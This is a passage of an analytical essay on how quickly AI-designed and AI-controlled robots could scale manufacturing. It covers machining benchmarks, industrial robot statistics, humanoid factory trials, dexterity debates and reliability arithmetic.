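The typical successful robot in *RoboBuilder* had 114 pieces, 2.6 times as many as the simplest successful robot for the same task, and would take about 80 minutes to assemble by hand. An analysis found 20 places where a part fitted earlier blocked the next one. The tasks rewarded only crossing the obstacle, low weight or speed, not ease of assembly.

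Designers also have to know what suppliers sell. A standard bearing is available from several makers, while an unusual one may need its own production line. A self-expanding system has to make or import every type of part it uses, so a robot that performs slightly worse but needs fewer types of part could be the better design.

### Can frontier models plan the machining?

In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (April 2025), Karvonen asked several models how to make a slender brass part that most machinists would consider routine. Most couldn't describe the part correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes could, but its plan clamped the part where a hole had to go and didn't account for a thin bar bending and vibrating under the cutter. Karvonen's solution is to start with a bar four times as thick as the finished part and cut it to its final diameter in one deep pass, so that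 the uncut metal supports the part. This contradicts the usual textbook advice, and machinists tend to learn it from each other.

A mechanical engineer who signs as Andy later tested models of Claude Opus 4.6's generation on two parts for a lathe, in *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*. The models chose suitable metal stock and clamping, and usually put the operations in the right order. They sometimes produced a workable plan for the easier part but never for the harder one, often because they left out a step that later steps depended on.

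The latest models do far better on geometry. In *MillBill* (2026), AI agents wrote complete machining programs for 100 parts, and a simulator measured how much of each part's surface was within 0.1 millimetres of the design. GPT-6 Astra averaged 94.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 83.0%. The MillBill system reached 97.4%. It uses a small open-weight model to choose tools and operations, and conventional software to calculate the cutter's path.

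Most of MillBill's success comes from the conventional software, which scored 97.0% without any language model. When the small model had to write the programs itself, it scored 7.9%, lower than the score for leaving the metal uncut. MillBill could also revise its programs after simulated cuts, while the two frontier models got no such feedback. MillBill's first attempts averaged 95.6%, only slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

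These percentages don't mean that 94% of the parts would be usable. A part with a small area out of tolerance may still be scrap, especially if the cutter has removed too much metal. The simulation also ignores tool wear, as well as the clamping, bending and vibration that were central to Gemini's mistakes in 2025. Newer models may well handle those three problems better too, but this test doesn't measure that.

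### What gets faster and what doesn't

According to Matthews and colleagues, designing a robot usually takes months or years of thinking, prototyping and testing. AI can already shorten some of this work considerably. GPT-6 Astra took 42 minutes on average to produce a simple design from text and about an hour and a half to produce a complex one. Zou and colleagues consider this too slow for an engineer waiting for an answer, but the delay would matter little in an automated design office running hundreds of copies of the model at once. Simulation and writing control code can speed up in the same way.

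Physical tests are harder to speed up. Nehme and colleagues needed about 240 hours to assemble, repair and test 135 robots, or less than two hours each, but these were small and made of snap-together parts. For humanoids, repeated rounds of building and testing can be prohibitively expensive, according to *Toward Physical Recursive Self-Improvement* (2025). Better simulation reduces the number of rounds, but it can't yet replace physical tests, as the 15 failed brick robots show.

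Before mass production, a factory also needs tooling, such as moulds, dies and fixtures, which someone has to cut from metal and try out. An endurance test of a robot joint meant to last 10,000 hours takes almost 14 months if the joint runs continuously for its full intended life. Engineers can test many joints in parallel or overload them to make them wear faster, but overloading may cause different failures from those in normal use. Karvonen points out that some manufacturing defects appear only as slightly higher failure rates years later. Certification, where the law or a customer requires it, often has to wait for test results, and a later design change can mean repeating some tests.

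Suppose a new robot takes 24 months to develop, with 10 months for design (drawing, simulation and code) and 14 for tooling, endurance tests and certification. If AI makes design ten times faster, the total falls to 15 months, and even instant design would only reduce it to 14.

A government or company in a hurry could avoid part of this delay by starting with existing robots, putting new models to work while endurance tests are still running, and waiving certification in places without people, much as the special economic zones in *AI 2027* waive the usual rules. The risk is building a million robots before discovering that they all have the same weak joint.

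## How far factories are automated today

The best evidence on how many robots work in factories is a yearly count by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association. In 2024, factories installed 542,000 industrial robots, most of them programmable arms, and had about 4.7 million in use. Both numbers rose in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026).

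| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots installed worldwide | 542,000 | just over 600,000 |
| Installed in China | 295,000 (54%) | 354,000 (59%) |
| Installed elsewhere | 247,000 | about 246,000 |
| Robots in use | 4.66 million | about 5 million |
| Robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing workers | 132 | 152 |

All of the net growth in installations came from China. The United States, India and Brazil also installed more robots than the year before, but Japan installed 19% fewer and Germany 8% fewer, and these changes roughly cancelled out.

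The stock of robots grew by 9%, a rate that would double it in about eight years. Forethought tentatively estimates a doubling time of about one year early in an industrial explosion. The stock rose by about 420,000 robots, so nearly a third of the 600,000 new ones replaced robots that went out of service. IFR expects installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and then grow by about 7% a year, to 806,000 in 2029. Its last forecast for 2025 was 575,000, which was only slightly too low.

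On average, there are about 150 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026) puts South Korea far ahead, with about 1,100. Germany has 469, the United States 323 and China 193.

These ratios depend heavily on how statisticians count workers. China ranked third with 470 robots per 10,000 workers in 2023, according to Korea Herald's *S. Korea leads world in industrial robot adoption* (2024). IFR then switched to updated Chinese employment data, and its *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026) gives only 166 for 2024, although China had more robots than before. South Korea's figure fell from 1,220 to 1,066 in one year, presumably for a similar reason. China has by far the most robots, but most of its huge manufacturing workforce doesn't work near one.

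China's government counts robots as they are produced, and its numbers are much larger than IFR's. Chinese factories made 98,677 industrial robots in July 2026 and 635,056 in the first seven months of the year, 28.5% more than a year earlier, according to Kanchwala's *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (2026). The seven-month total exceeds IFR's worldwide count for all of 2025. Exports can't explain the difference, so the official count probably includes simpler machines that IFR leaves out. The Chinese figures are useful for following the trend, but they can't be added to IFR's or compared with them.

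### Why growth stalled after the pandemic

Industrial robot installations reached a record in 2022, and the 2024 total was 2% lower (Evertiq, 2025). The Economist describes a rush to automate during the pandemic, followed by weak demand as manufacturing slowed, particularly in Europe. The regional figures for 2024 fit this account. Installations fell by 8% in Europe, 10% in the Americas and 4% in Japan, while China set a record, according to ZDNet Korea's *산업용 로봇 설치 10년 새 2배↑* (2025). In Britain they fell by 35% after a tax break for investment ended.

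The flat years look more like an ordinary investment cycle than a technical limit. Manufacturers buy robots when they expect to sell more cars or phones, and they stop when orders fall. Robot makers could probably have built more arms in 2024 if demand had been higher. Self-expanding production would have a different source of demand, because much of its output would go into new factories. The flat years are weak evidence about how fast robot production could grow if a government or a rich company decided to buy as many robots as it could.

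### Why robots do the same thing all day

The electronics, car, and metal and machinery industries took 72% of the robots that China installed in 2025, according to figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Much of the work in these industries is repeating the same few movements on many identical parts.

*The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains why robots rarely do anything else. A conventional arm follows a fixed path. If a door panel arrives two centimetres to the left, the arm welds in the wrong place. The factory therefore has to deliver every part in the same position and angle, which takes fixtures, feeders and conveyors built for that part. The arm could also injure someone, so it usually works in a fenced cell. American safety guidance calls for slowing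 robots when people are near and cutting the power for maintenance.

Integration includes designing the cell, building the fixtures, and writing and testing the program. It makes up most of the cost of installing a robot, according to FAI, so it exceeds the price of the arm. Suppose an arm costs $50,000 and integration costs three times as much. The $200,000 total works out to 20 cents a part over a million parts, but over a thousand parts it is $200 each, and a person will nearly always be cheaper.

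In the same example, halving the price of the arm lowers the total by only 12.5%. If robots made robot arms cheaper, a small workshop would therefore save little unless the engineering around the arm became cheaper too. AI might help more with that engineering than with making the arm, since much of the engineering is design and programming.

Some automated factories are becoming more flexible. Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, took robots that had fitted the home button on older models and reprogrammed them to install microchips. Siemens's highly automated Amberg plant makes 1,500 variants of its machine controllers, which shows that such a factory can handle variety if engineers know the variants in advance. Manufacturers have also added cameras and machine learning that let some robot arms correct their own paths, but FAI judges that these arms still manage only repetitive and predictable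 work.

### Factories with the lights off

A "lights-out" factory runs without people on the floor. General Motors tried to create one in Saginaw, Michigan, in the 1980s. According to The Economist, the robots couldn't tell car models apart, fit bumpers or paint properly, and the company eventually closed the plant.

FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, has done much better with a narrower task. In its most automated plants, robots assemble other robots with very little supervision. According to press accounts from the early 2000s that are still repeated today, one plant made about 50 robots a day and ran unsupervised for up to 30 days. Those figures describe a best case. Xiaomi's phone plants in China also run with few people.

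FAI points out that the machines in both companies' plants repeat nearly the same motions, and that people have to reprogram them whenever the production process changes. The plants therefore run unattended only between human interventions. People design the line, set it up, change it over to new models and bring in the parts that the plant doesn't make. FANUC has shown that robots can assemble robots for weeks at a time. But its plants have existed for decades without causing runaway growth, because assembly is only one step in production and the company makes only as many robots as it can sell.

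Several Chinese companies opened production lines for humanoid robots in 2026 and described them as highly automated. Xpeng, a carmaker, claims that more than 80% of the core processes on its line are automated and plans volume production by the end of 2026, according to TechNode (2026). A line in Foshan, in southern China, automates 92% of its key processes and assembles the most precise transmission parts with errors of at most 0.02 millimetres, according to *Automated humanoids production line in place* (Qiu, 2026).

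According to the industry blog Xpert.Digital, people in Foshan still adjust the workstations, wire sensitive electronics by hand and clamp the finished robots into test rigs. A blog is a weak source, but these are the jobs one would expect to be left for people, and they are compatible with the 92% figure. That figure is a share of processes, not of labour, and the last few processes tend to be slow. If 92 steps out of 100 run automatically and each of the other eight takes ten times as long, people account for nearly half the total working time. The figure also depends on who decides which processes are "key".

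### UBTech's robots that help build robots

The most publicised case is a factory in Liuzhou that UBTech, a Shenzhen robot maker, opened on 12 September 2026. The company describes it as robots making robots. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports a floor area of 14,000 square metres and a planned capacity of more than 10,000 humanoids a year, one every ten minutes.

UBTech's own robots mostly move things. Two wheeled models, the Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2, unstack and stack boxes, load materials and carry them to the workstations. They use 3D vision to cope with boxes that have shifted or stacks that have changed shape, according to 张 and 刘's *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人* (2026), a Shenzhen News report illustrated with the company's pictures. If that works reliably, it is an advance over an arm that needs every part in exactly the right place. The reports do not name the Walker,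 the two-legged robot that the plant also makes, among the machines working there. MERICS's *UBTech* notes that in January 2026 UBTech itself said the latest Walker was at most half as efficient as a human worker.

People still do part of the final assembly. Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*, a Turkish newspaper article, says that humanoids do not assemble other humanoids from start to finish. Human workers do much of the precise assembly with specialised machines, lifting aids, rotating workbenches and collaborative arms (light robot arms that can work next to people without a fence). Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người* adds that these arms help workers tighten screws and finish parts. Each robot has more than 2,000 screws in over 50 sizes, and a separate system supplies the right screw, sets the tightening force and records the result.

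The output figures are design targets. At one robot every ten minutes, building 10,000 robots takes about 1,670 hours, or one eight-hour shift a day for 208 days of the year. The plan therefore doesn't require unstaffed night shifts. UBTech is also far from needing this capacity, since it sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026.

The plant's closure is low, because the motors, gearboxes, batteries and sensors come from China's existing electronics and car suppliers. The Cruzr robots carry boxes, which they could also do in a warehouse. The new feature in Liuzhou is that a robot maker uses its own product in its own factory, so a better Cruzr would make the next one slightly cheaper. The effect must be small for now, because carrying boxes accounts for little of the cost of making a humanoid.

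### Does automation need hands?

In *Toward deep automation*, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that simple machines already do most of the moving in mass production. Few people call these machines robots, and IFR's count leaves most of them out. A bottling plant, for example, can run almost automatically without a robot arm. Drexler thinks it is a mistake to picture factories full of humanoids, which would only take over the jobs left to people in factories designed for people, and would be slow and expensive at them. As an example of the expense, he cites a robot hand that cost €110,000 in 2022, including installation and training.

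He supports this with a calculation for a hypothetical product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A general-purpose robot performs them one after another, while a specialised line has 1,000 simple devices that each perform one motion and pass the product on. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the line makes ten times as much as 1,000 robots at a hundredth of the price, or 1,000 times as much output for the same money.

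Drexler considers designing and building those 1,000 devices the main bottleneck. He expects AI to do the designing, and computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers to make the parts. Engineers or AI systems would design products and machines together, so that each product suits the machines that make it. Assembling the devices would still take dexterity, but only once per production line, and people could do it where necessary. He therefore ranks human-like dexterity among the least important parts of automation, although it is one of the hardest.

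The factor of 1,000 assumes there is demand for everything the line can make. If a robot needs ten seconds for each motion, the specialised line finishes a product every second, or about 31 million a year, and costs as much as ten robots, which would make about 31,000 a year. Robots are therefore cheaper for a factory that needs fewer than 31,000 a year, even before counting the cost of designing the devices. This break-even point doesn't depend on how many motions the product takes, because a product with more motions needs a more expensive line but also takes each robot longer to make.

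On these assumptions, 10,000 humanoids a year are too few to justify a specialised line, but the 20 million or more screws they contain easily justify one. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest for parts, and it would apply to whole robots once production reached hundreds of thousands a year. Until then, the industry would still need flexible machines or people for final assembly.

FAI agrees with him about humanoids, which it regards as useful mainly for the transition. It compares them to the first electric motors in factories, which owners put where the steam engines had been. This gained them little until engineers rearranged the whole floor around the flow of production. But FAI also lists jobs that a chain of simple devices can't easily do. Workers still assemble a car's wiring harness, a branching bundle of cables, almost entirely by hand because a cable bends differently each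 time. Cloth causes the same problem in sewing. Castings come out of the mould with ridges of excess metal that vary slightly, so people still grind many of the ridges off by hand, in heat and dust.

Drexler would presumably respond by changing the product. Some textile firms already do something similar by stiffening cloth with chemicals so that a robot can handle it like sheet metal. A robot designed for automatic assembly could have rigid circuit boards and plug-in connectors instead of many of its loose cables. But cables that cross a moving joint have to bend, so redesign can reduce the wiring but probably can't eliminate it.

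Maintenance is a more serious difficulty, because the need for it grows with the number of machines. If each of 1,000 devices jams on average once in 1,000 days, the line stops about once a day. Someone has to find the fault, reach into a cramped space and free or replace a part that may have bent or broken in a way nobody expected. Engineers can add spare devices and make modules easy to swap, which turns some repairs into replacements. But the broken module still needs repair or recycling, and the swapping mechanism can jam too.

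Drexler's argument allows for this, since he forecasts deep cuts in labour, not its disappearance. A few technicians for each line are a minor expense for a company that wants cheaper goods, but they matter much more if production is supposed to keep doubling. If one technician can look after 50 machines, a country with a million technicians can run 50 million machines. After that, the number of machines can grow only as fast as people train more technicians or robots learn to do the repairs.

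## Which manual jobs robots can do

A self-expanding economy would need people only for jobs that machines couldn't do. Damon Binder estimated how many of its jobs would be manual, starting from American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. He replaced the human labour in these tables with robots and computer chips. An economy that mainly makes more of itself consists mostly of construction, machinery, electrical equipment, computers and other heavy industry, with hardly any waiters, doctors or teachers.

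Binder then took the tasks of each remaining occupation from O*NET, an American database of occupations. He weighted each task by the number of people who do it and sorted the tasks by what a machine would need in order to take over:

| Type of work | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible to do remotely | about 53% |
| Operating vehicles, cranes and other machines | 6% |
| Inspecting things by eye or instrument | 8% |
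| Manual work in factories | about 16% |
| Manual work outdoors | about 11% |
| Manual maintenance and repair | about 6% |

Most of the remote work is routine data collection, paperwork and coordination. To replace a driver or crane operator, a machine needs sensors and an AI that sends the control signals. Driverless taxis and mining trucks already work this way in some places. Fixed instruments can do most inspections, and drones can take readings elsewhere. The other 33% requires movement and hands.

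These are shares of tasks, not of working hours. If a welder spends seven hours a day welding and one hour on forms, and O*NET lists one task for each, paperwork counts as half the job. The manual share of working time could therefore be well above 33%. Sorting the tasks also takes judgement, because many belong in two groups. For example, a mechanic may have to take a pump apart to inspect it.

Binder also assumes AGI, by which he means AI that can do essentially all remote work. His table therefore shows which jobs need a robot body, not whether today's robots can do them. He guesses that existing robots couldn't do a few percent of the tasks even with AGI in control. The share of work left to people limits how much production can grow. The same workforce could support only three times as much production if people still had to do a third of the work, but 33 times as much if they had to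 do 3%.

### How robots learn manual work

Most industrial robots in use follow scripted or teleoperated routines, according to the research group Epoch AI. A robot that has to cope with variation usually learns by imitation. An operator moves a second copy of the robot by hand, or uses a virtual-reality headset and controllers, and the robot makes the same movements while a computer records them. The roboticist Benjie Holson, quoted in Rodney Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, says developers record a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times. A neural network then learns which movement to make in response to the camera images.

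Many recent systems are vision-language-action models. Developers take a model that has already learned from images and text and train it further on robot recordings. The resulting model receives camera images and an instruction, such as "put the battery in the box", and returns movements. Many of these models produce a movement piece by piece, as a chatbot produces words, which is too slow for fast control, according to *ActionFlow* (2025). Others produce a whole series of movements at once. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this and related changes raised one model's success rate on a simulated test called LIBERO from 76.5% to 97.1% and made it 26 times as fast.

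Imitation alone rarely makes a robot better than its teacher, so some developers add reinforcement learning. In a method called RECAP, the robot practises the job and an expert steps in to correct it. A second network estimates how well the job is going, and the software uses that estimate to calculate whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. The robot then learns to favour the better actions. RECAP more than doubled output and roughly halved failures on its hardest tasks, which included folding laundry and making espresso.

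Recording robots is expensive, so some companies record people instead. The robotics company Generalist trained its model on half a million hours of data from cheap devices that people wore while using their hands. According to Generalist's *GEN-1*, the model needed only about an hour of robot data to learn each new job.

General language models have recently become good at controlling robots too. In a simulated test by Nvidia, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 74.8% of tasks without training on robot data, compared with 51.0% for the best dedicated robot model on the leaderboard, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). But each success cost about $36 in computing. A cheaper set-up succeeded 66.3% of the time but took almost 19 seconds for each response, while dedicated models respond in milliseconds.

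An obvious solution, as in factory control, is to put a slow planner above a fast controller. The language model decides what to do next and checks the result, and the controller moves the motors. An experiment with robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright shows how much this division of labour matters. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that researchers gave the successor to GPT-6 Astra tools for setting speeds and sending several commands at once. With these tools, the same model succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts, up from 5 of 10, and its median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

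### How well they do it

Robots can now do some jobs almost perfectly after practising them. Generalist's GEN-1 model succeeded 99% of the time on several tasks, such as folding boxes and packing phones, where the company's previous model averaged 64%. It folded a box in 12 seconds, almost three times as fast as earlier robots. In its longest runs without help, it packed 1,800 blocks, folded more than 200 boxes and folded 86 T-shirts. These are the company's own figures, and folding 86 T-shirts in a row is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. Generalist says that other tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

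Independent tests of models that anyone can download gave much worse results. Positronic Robotics had a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper move wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. *Introducing PhAIL*, its account of the test, compares the best AI model with people doing the same job:

| Who did the work | Items per hour |
|---|---|
| A person with bare hands | 1,331 |
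| A person controlling the robot arm | 330 |
| The best AI model controlling the robot arm | 64 |

A person controlling the robot arm took four times as long as with bare hands, and the AI took five times as long as the person controlling the arm. The AI moved about half the items before time ran out and needed help about every four minutes. In a fuller analysis, *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) found that the best models took about seven times as long per item as a person controlling the arm. Each model had only about 13 hours of demonstrations and standard training settings, so a company that tuned a model for this job could probably do better.

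*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 18 harder tasks with real two-armed robots, such as inserting tubes, hanging up mugs and putting the cap on a pen. The best model succeeded in 12.8% of attempts. Experts controlling the same robots succeeded every time, so the failures evidently came from the software rather than the robots' bodies.

In the simulated part of the test, changing the background, lighting and clutter cut the best model's score by 93%. The model that reached 97.1% on LIBERO succeeded in 0.02% of attempts on this test. A high score on one test is therefore a poor guide to how well a robot will do in a different workplace. Even with better training, Figure's humanoids completed 56% of household jobs in 30 homes that were new to them, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

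But progress has been very fast since the summer of 2026. The best result on RoboDojo's simulated tasks rose from 8.8% in July to about 36% by 1 December, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). On 16 real two-armed tasks set by the company XDOF, OpenAI's best model went from 19.6% to 41.2% in two months, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026).

Speed and cost are further behind. Playground, which ranks robot software, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks in a RoboDojo test with real robots. Each finished task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground calculates that if the pace of improvement since September holds for another year, the best model will finish nine in ten, in about three minutes and for $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years,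 it would finish only about a quarter. The faster forecast extrapolates from only three months, but results from early 2026 are already out of date.

### Do robots need hands like ours?

Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, doubts that today's humanoids will ever become dexterous. He points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. These receptors register pressure, vibration and when an object starts to slip. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she took four times as long and dropped or fumbled several matches.

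Brooks also rejects the hope that enough video will make up for the missing sense. Computers learned to recognise speech and images from huge collections of data, but engineers had already spent decades finding out how to record sound and pictures without losing what people need to understand them. Nobody has done this for touch. A video of a person tightening a nut doesn't record how hard the fingers press, so a robot that learns from it has to guess. He expects it to take more than ten years before humanoids with even minimal dexterity make a profit. (Brooks has a commercial interest here, since his present company sells wheeled warehouse robots.)

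Binder accepts that no robot hand matches a human one but thinks this hardly matters for industry. People who have lost an arm can farm, weld and work in construction with a split hook, a prosthesis with two rigid fingers that the wearer opens with a cable. The woman with numb fingertips also managed to light the match eventually. Factories can also avoid the need for hands. Engineers can mount a screwdriver directly on a machine's arm, and automatic screwdriving stations already detect a crooked screw from the resistance to turning.

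But people with a split hook have a human brain, often have a healthy second hand, and can feel some force through the cable. They show what a simple gripper can do under excellent control, which current software doesn't provide. The experts in *RoboDojo* are more direct evidence of this, because they completed all 18 tasks using robot arms.

Simple grippers seem to slow work down. In Positronic's test, a person using the robot arm took four times as long as one using bare hands, although part of the delay came from the remote control. A robot could make up for this by working longer. At a quarter of a person's speed, it would do as much in a 168-hour week as a person does in 42 hours, if it never stopped for charging or repairs.

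Robots have also completed some of the tasks Brooks cites from Holson's "Humanoid Olympic Games", a set of 15 challenges such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Holson expected them to take years, but the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. It did most of them with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

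Robots still use their fingers poorly. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. Laurente-Ticong reports that none put any laundry into a washing machine, and that they racked five dishes in total in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. In every successful attempt to lift a box onto a shelf, the model pressed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers.

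Better touch sensors exist. Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* describes a hand by the Singapore company Sharpa with over 1,000 sensors in each fingertip, about as many as Brooks counts in a human fingertip. Sharpa's best hands cost $50,000 each, according to ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from a 2026 robotics conference. Some complete humanoids cost less than half that. A robot also has to learn what the signals mean, and so far there is little touch data to learn from.

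Car wiring harnesses test both arguments. Machines can already cut, strip, join and tape the wires, but none can lay out a whole harness, and laboratory robots are only beginning to guide single wires into clamps. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* estimates that it will be at least eight more years before humanoids do this work in car factories. Touch is only part of the difficulty. The robot mainly has to predict how a cable will bend, and cameras can help with that because the harness lies in full view on a board. In XDOF's test, GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Eight years therefore looks pessimistic for laying out the cables. Pushing a connector in until it clicks may take longer to automate because a robot has to sense the force.

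Repairs in cramped spaces fit Brooks's argument much better. A mechanic who reaches behind a pipe to loosen a bolt can't see the bolt, and neither can a robot if its own arm blocks the camera. Brooks's example is finding an object in the inner pocket of a bag. When a reader objected that one woman born without touch lives independently and has a job, he replied that people without touch can't do such blind searches. Binder agrees that automation may lag longest in this kind of work.

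Swappable modules can reduce this problem in new equipment, and airlines and data centres already make repairs by replacing parts. But the equipment in existing mines, power stations and chemical plants was designed for human arms. An early robot economy would depend on these old plants for its materials, so it would still need mechanics when it was meant to grow fastest.

### Humanoids in factories

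Factory trials show how today's humanoids cope with real work. Market Business News describes BMW's trial in South Carolina, and City News Service one at ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. Maxam (2026), in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*, covers Xiaomi's car plant, and Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) includes a trial of a robot called G2 at an electronics manufacturer. All the results come from the companies:

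| Robot and place | Job | Running time | Result | Average time per part or task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW | Placing sheet metal for welding | 1,250 hours | 90,000 parts | 50 seconds |
| 15 Kuavo robots, ZhaoFeng | Loading bearing parts | 1,000 hours | 60,000 parts, 98% success | 60 seconds |
| Humanoids, Xiaomi | Sorting parts | One 8-hour shift | 98% success by July 2026 | – |
| G2, electronics plant | Factory tasks | 8 hours | 2,283 tasks without an error | 13 seconds |

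The jobs are narrow. Figure 02 did the same operation for the whole trial, in an area BMW had prepared for it, while the people around it switched between tasks and handled anything unusual. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* points out that carmakers rarely publish how long a person takes to do the same job, so BMW's figures show endurance more than productivity.

ZhaoFeng reports that its robots need 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker needs about 15. The average of 60 seconds is longer, presumably because the robots sometimes waited. If the 1,000 hours of running time are the total for all 15 robots, each worked for only 67 hours in about a year.

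The robots also took a lot of preparation. In *“非人类员工”进汽车零部件工厂打工*, 郑 (2026) describes visiting the factory in October and speaking to its chairman, Kong Aixiang. Kong had expected to unpack the robots, charge them and switch them on like a phone, but at first they fell over and dropped parts. They needed about 15,000 practice grasps. Oil stains, changing light and people walking past caused problems that hadn't come up in the laboratory. Kong hopes to reach 15 seconds per part within a year, but even at that speed he expects the robots to take three to four years to pay for themselves.

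Robots are already faster than people at some jobs. On a line for seat-belt parts, the G2 cut screw threads in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. Robots from the sewing company Aitu separate pieces of fabric with 97% success, though only for one product and one type of cloth. Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that humanoids can do individual processes well but can't yet run a whole production flow without people.

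Robots had different faults in a less orderly workplace. Six humanoids made by the Chinese company AgiBot completed 1,730 tasks in 24 hours at a Shanghai convenience store, 683 of which were greeting customers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robots Put On 24-Hour Shift At China Convenience Store*. When the cleaning robot came across a full rubbish bin, it left its route, wandered out of the shop and didn't find its way back. Another robot was too slow to notice empty shelves. Hands were only part of the problem, and a better planner might have prevented both faults.

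Centrum.cz lists battery life, cooling and safe work without barriers among the unsolved technical problems. Short battery life mostly raises costs and wouldn't stop production from expanding. If a humanoid worked for two hours and then charged for one, a factory would need three robots to keep two at work, or spare batteries that robots could swap.

Safety is harder to solve while people and robots share a building. A two-legged robot uses strong motors to stay upright, and if it falls, its metal legs can swing with great force. A robot twice as tall weighs about eight times as much, so full-size humanoids are much more dangerous than the small ones in many videos. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size robot while it is walking. He doesn't expect walking robots to be approved for areas with people until someone builds a much safer type.

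For now, factories use barriers, as BMW did. These take up space and prevent workers from stepping in to help. In a comment on Brooks's post, someone writing for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, says that safety standards for industrial robots have to expand to cover humanoids and that this work has begun. The safety problem shrinks as fewer people work in the factory, and it would be smallest in a plant that runs without them.

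### What 99.9% reliability means

A success rate usually describes one attempt from a carefully prepared start. *Habilis-β* (2026) criticises this measure because a factory robot has to begin each cycle from wherever the last one ended. A part left slightly crooked in one cycle can cause a failure in the next. Small error rates also add up over a long production line.

Suppose a product takes 100 steps, each of which succeeds 99.9% of the time regardless of the others. The chance that all 100 go well is 0.999^100, or about 90%. Suppose also that the line finishes one product a minute and that a person needs five minutes to clear each fault:

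| Success rate per step | Products finished without a fault | Faults per 1,000 products | People needed to clear faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 2,000 | 10 |
| 99% | 37% | 1,000 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 100 | 0.5 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 10 | 0.05 |

At 98%, the rate that ZhaoFeng and Xiaomi report, nearly every product would need human help. Ten people could still keep the line going, and if the work had taken 100 people before, the company would save 90% of the labour. But self-expanding production could grow only ten times as large with the same number of workers, because every new line would need another ten people.

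Even imperfect robots would need less human help if they corrected their own faults. If they noticed and corrected nine out of ten, a line with 99% success per step would need no more help than one with 99.9%. GEN-1 already corrects some of its faults. When a washer slips in its grip, it may put the washer down and pick it up again, or use the other hand. Binder expects AGI to handle most exceptions in this way. But a robot can only correct faults it notices, and a missing washer inside a closed gearbox may go unnoticed until the gearbox breaks.

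The arms break down far less often than the software needs help. Elite Robots (2026), which supplied arms for GEN-1, says its arms run for an average of 100,000 hours between failures, or more than 11 years of continuous work. The best AI model in Positronic's test needed help every four minutes. Better software could therefore remove most interruptions without changing the arms.

With enough robots, though, even rare breakdowns add up to a lot of repair work. Unitree's G1 humanoid has 29 joints. If each joint ran for 100,000 hours on average before failing, a robot would have a joint fail about every 3,450 hours, or less than five months of continuous work. A million such robots would have about 7,000 joint failures a day. At an hour per repair, fixing them would take nearly 900 mechanics working eight-hour shifts, and that number would double whenever the number of robots did. Swapping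 a joint on a bench is one of the easier repairs to automate, so robots could probably take over much of this work before they can do harder repairs, such as fixing an old pump behind a pipe.

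## How many robots could be built, and how soon

A million humanoids would be about 60 times as many as the world made in 2025. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, ask how fast output could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Their study, for Epoch AI, starts from the output of 2025 and its trend since 2022:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
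|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

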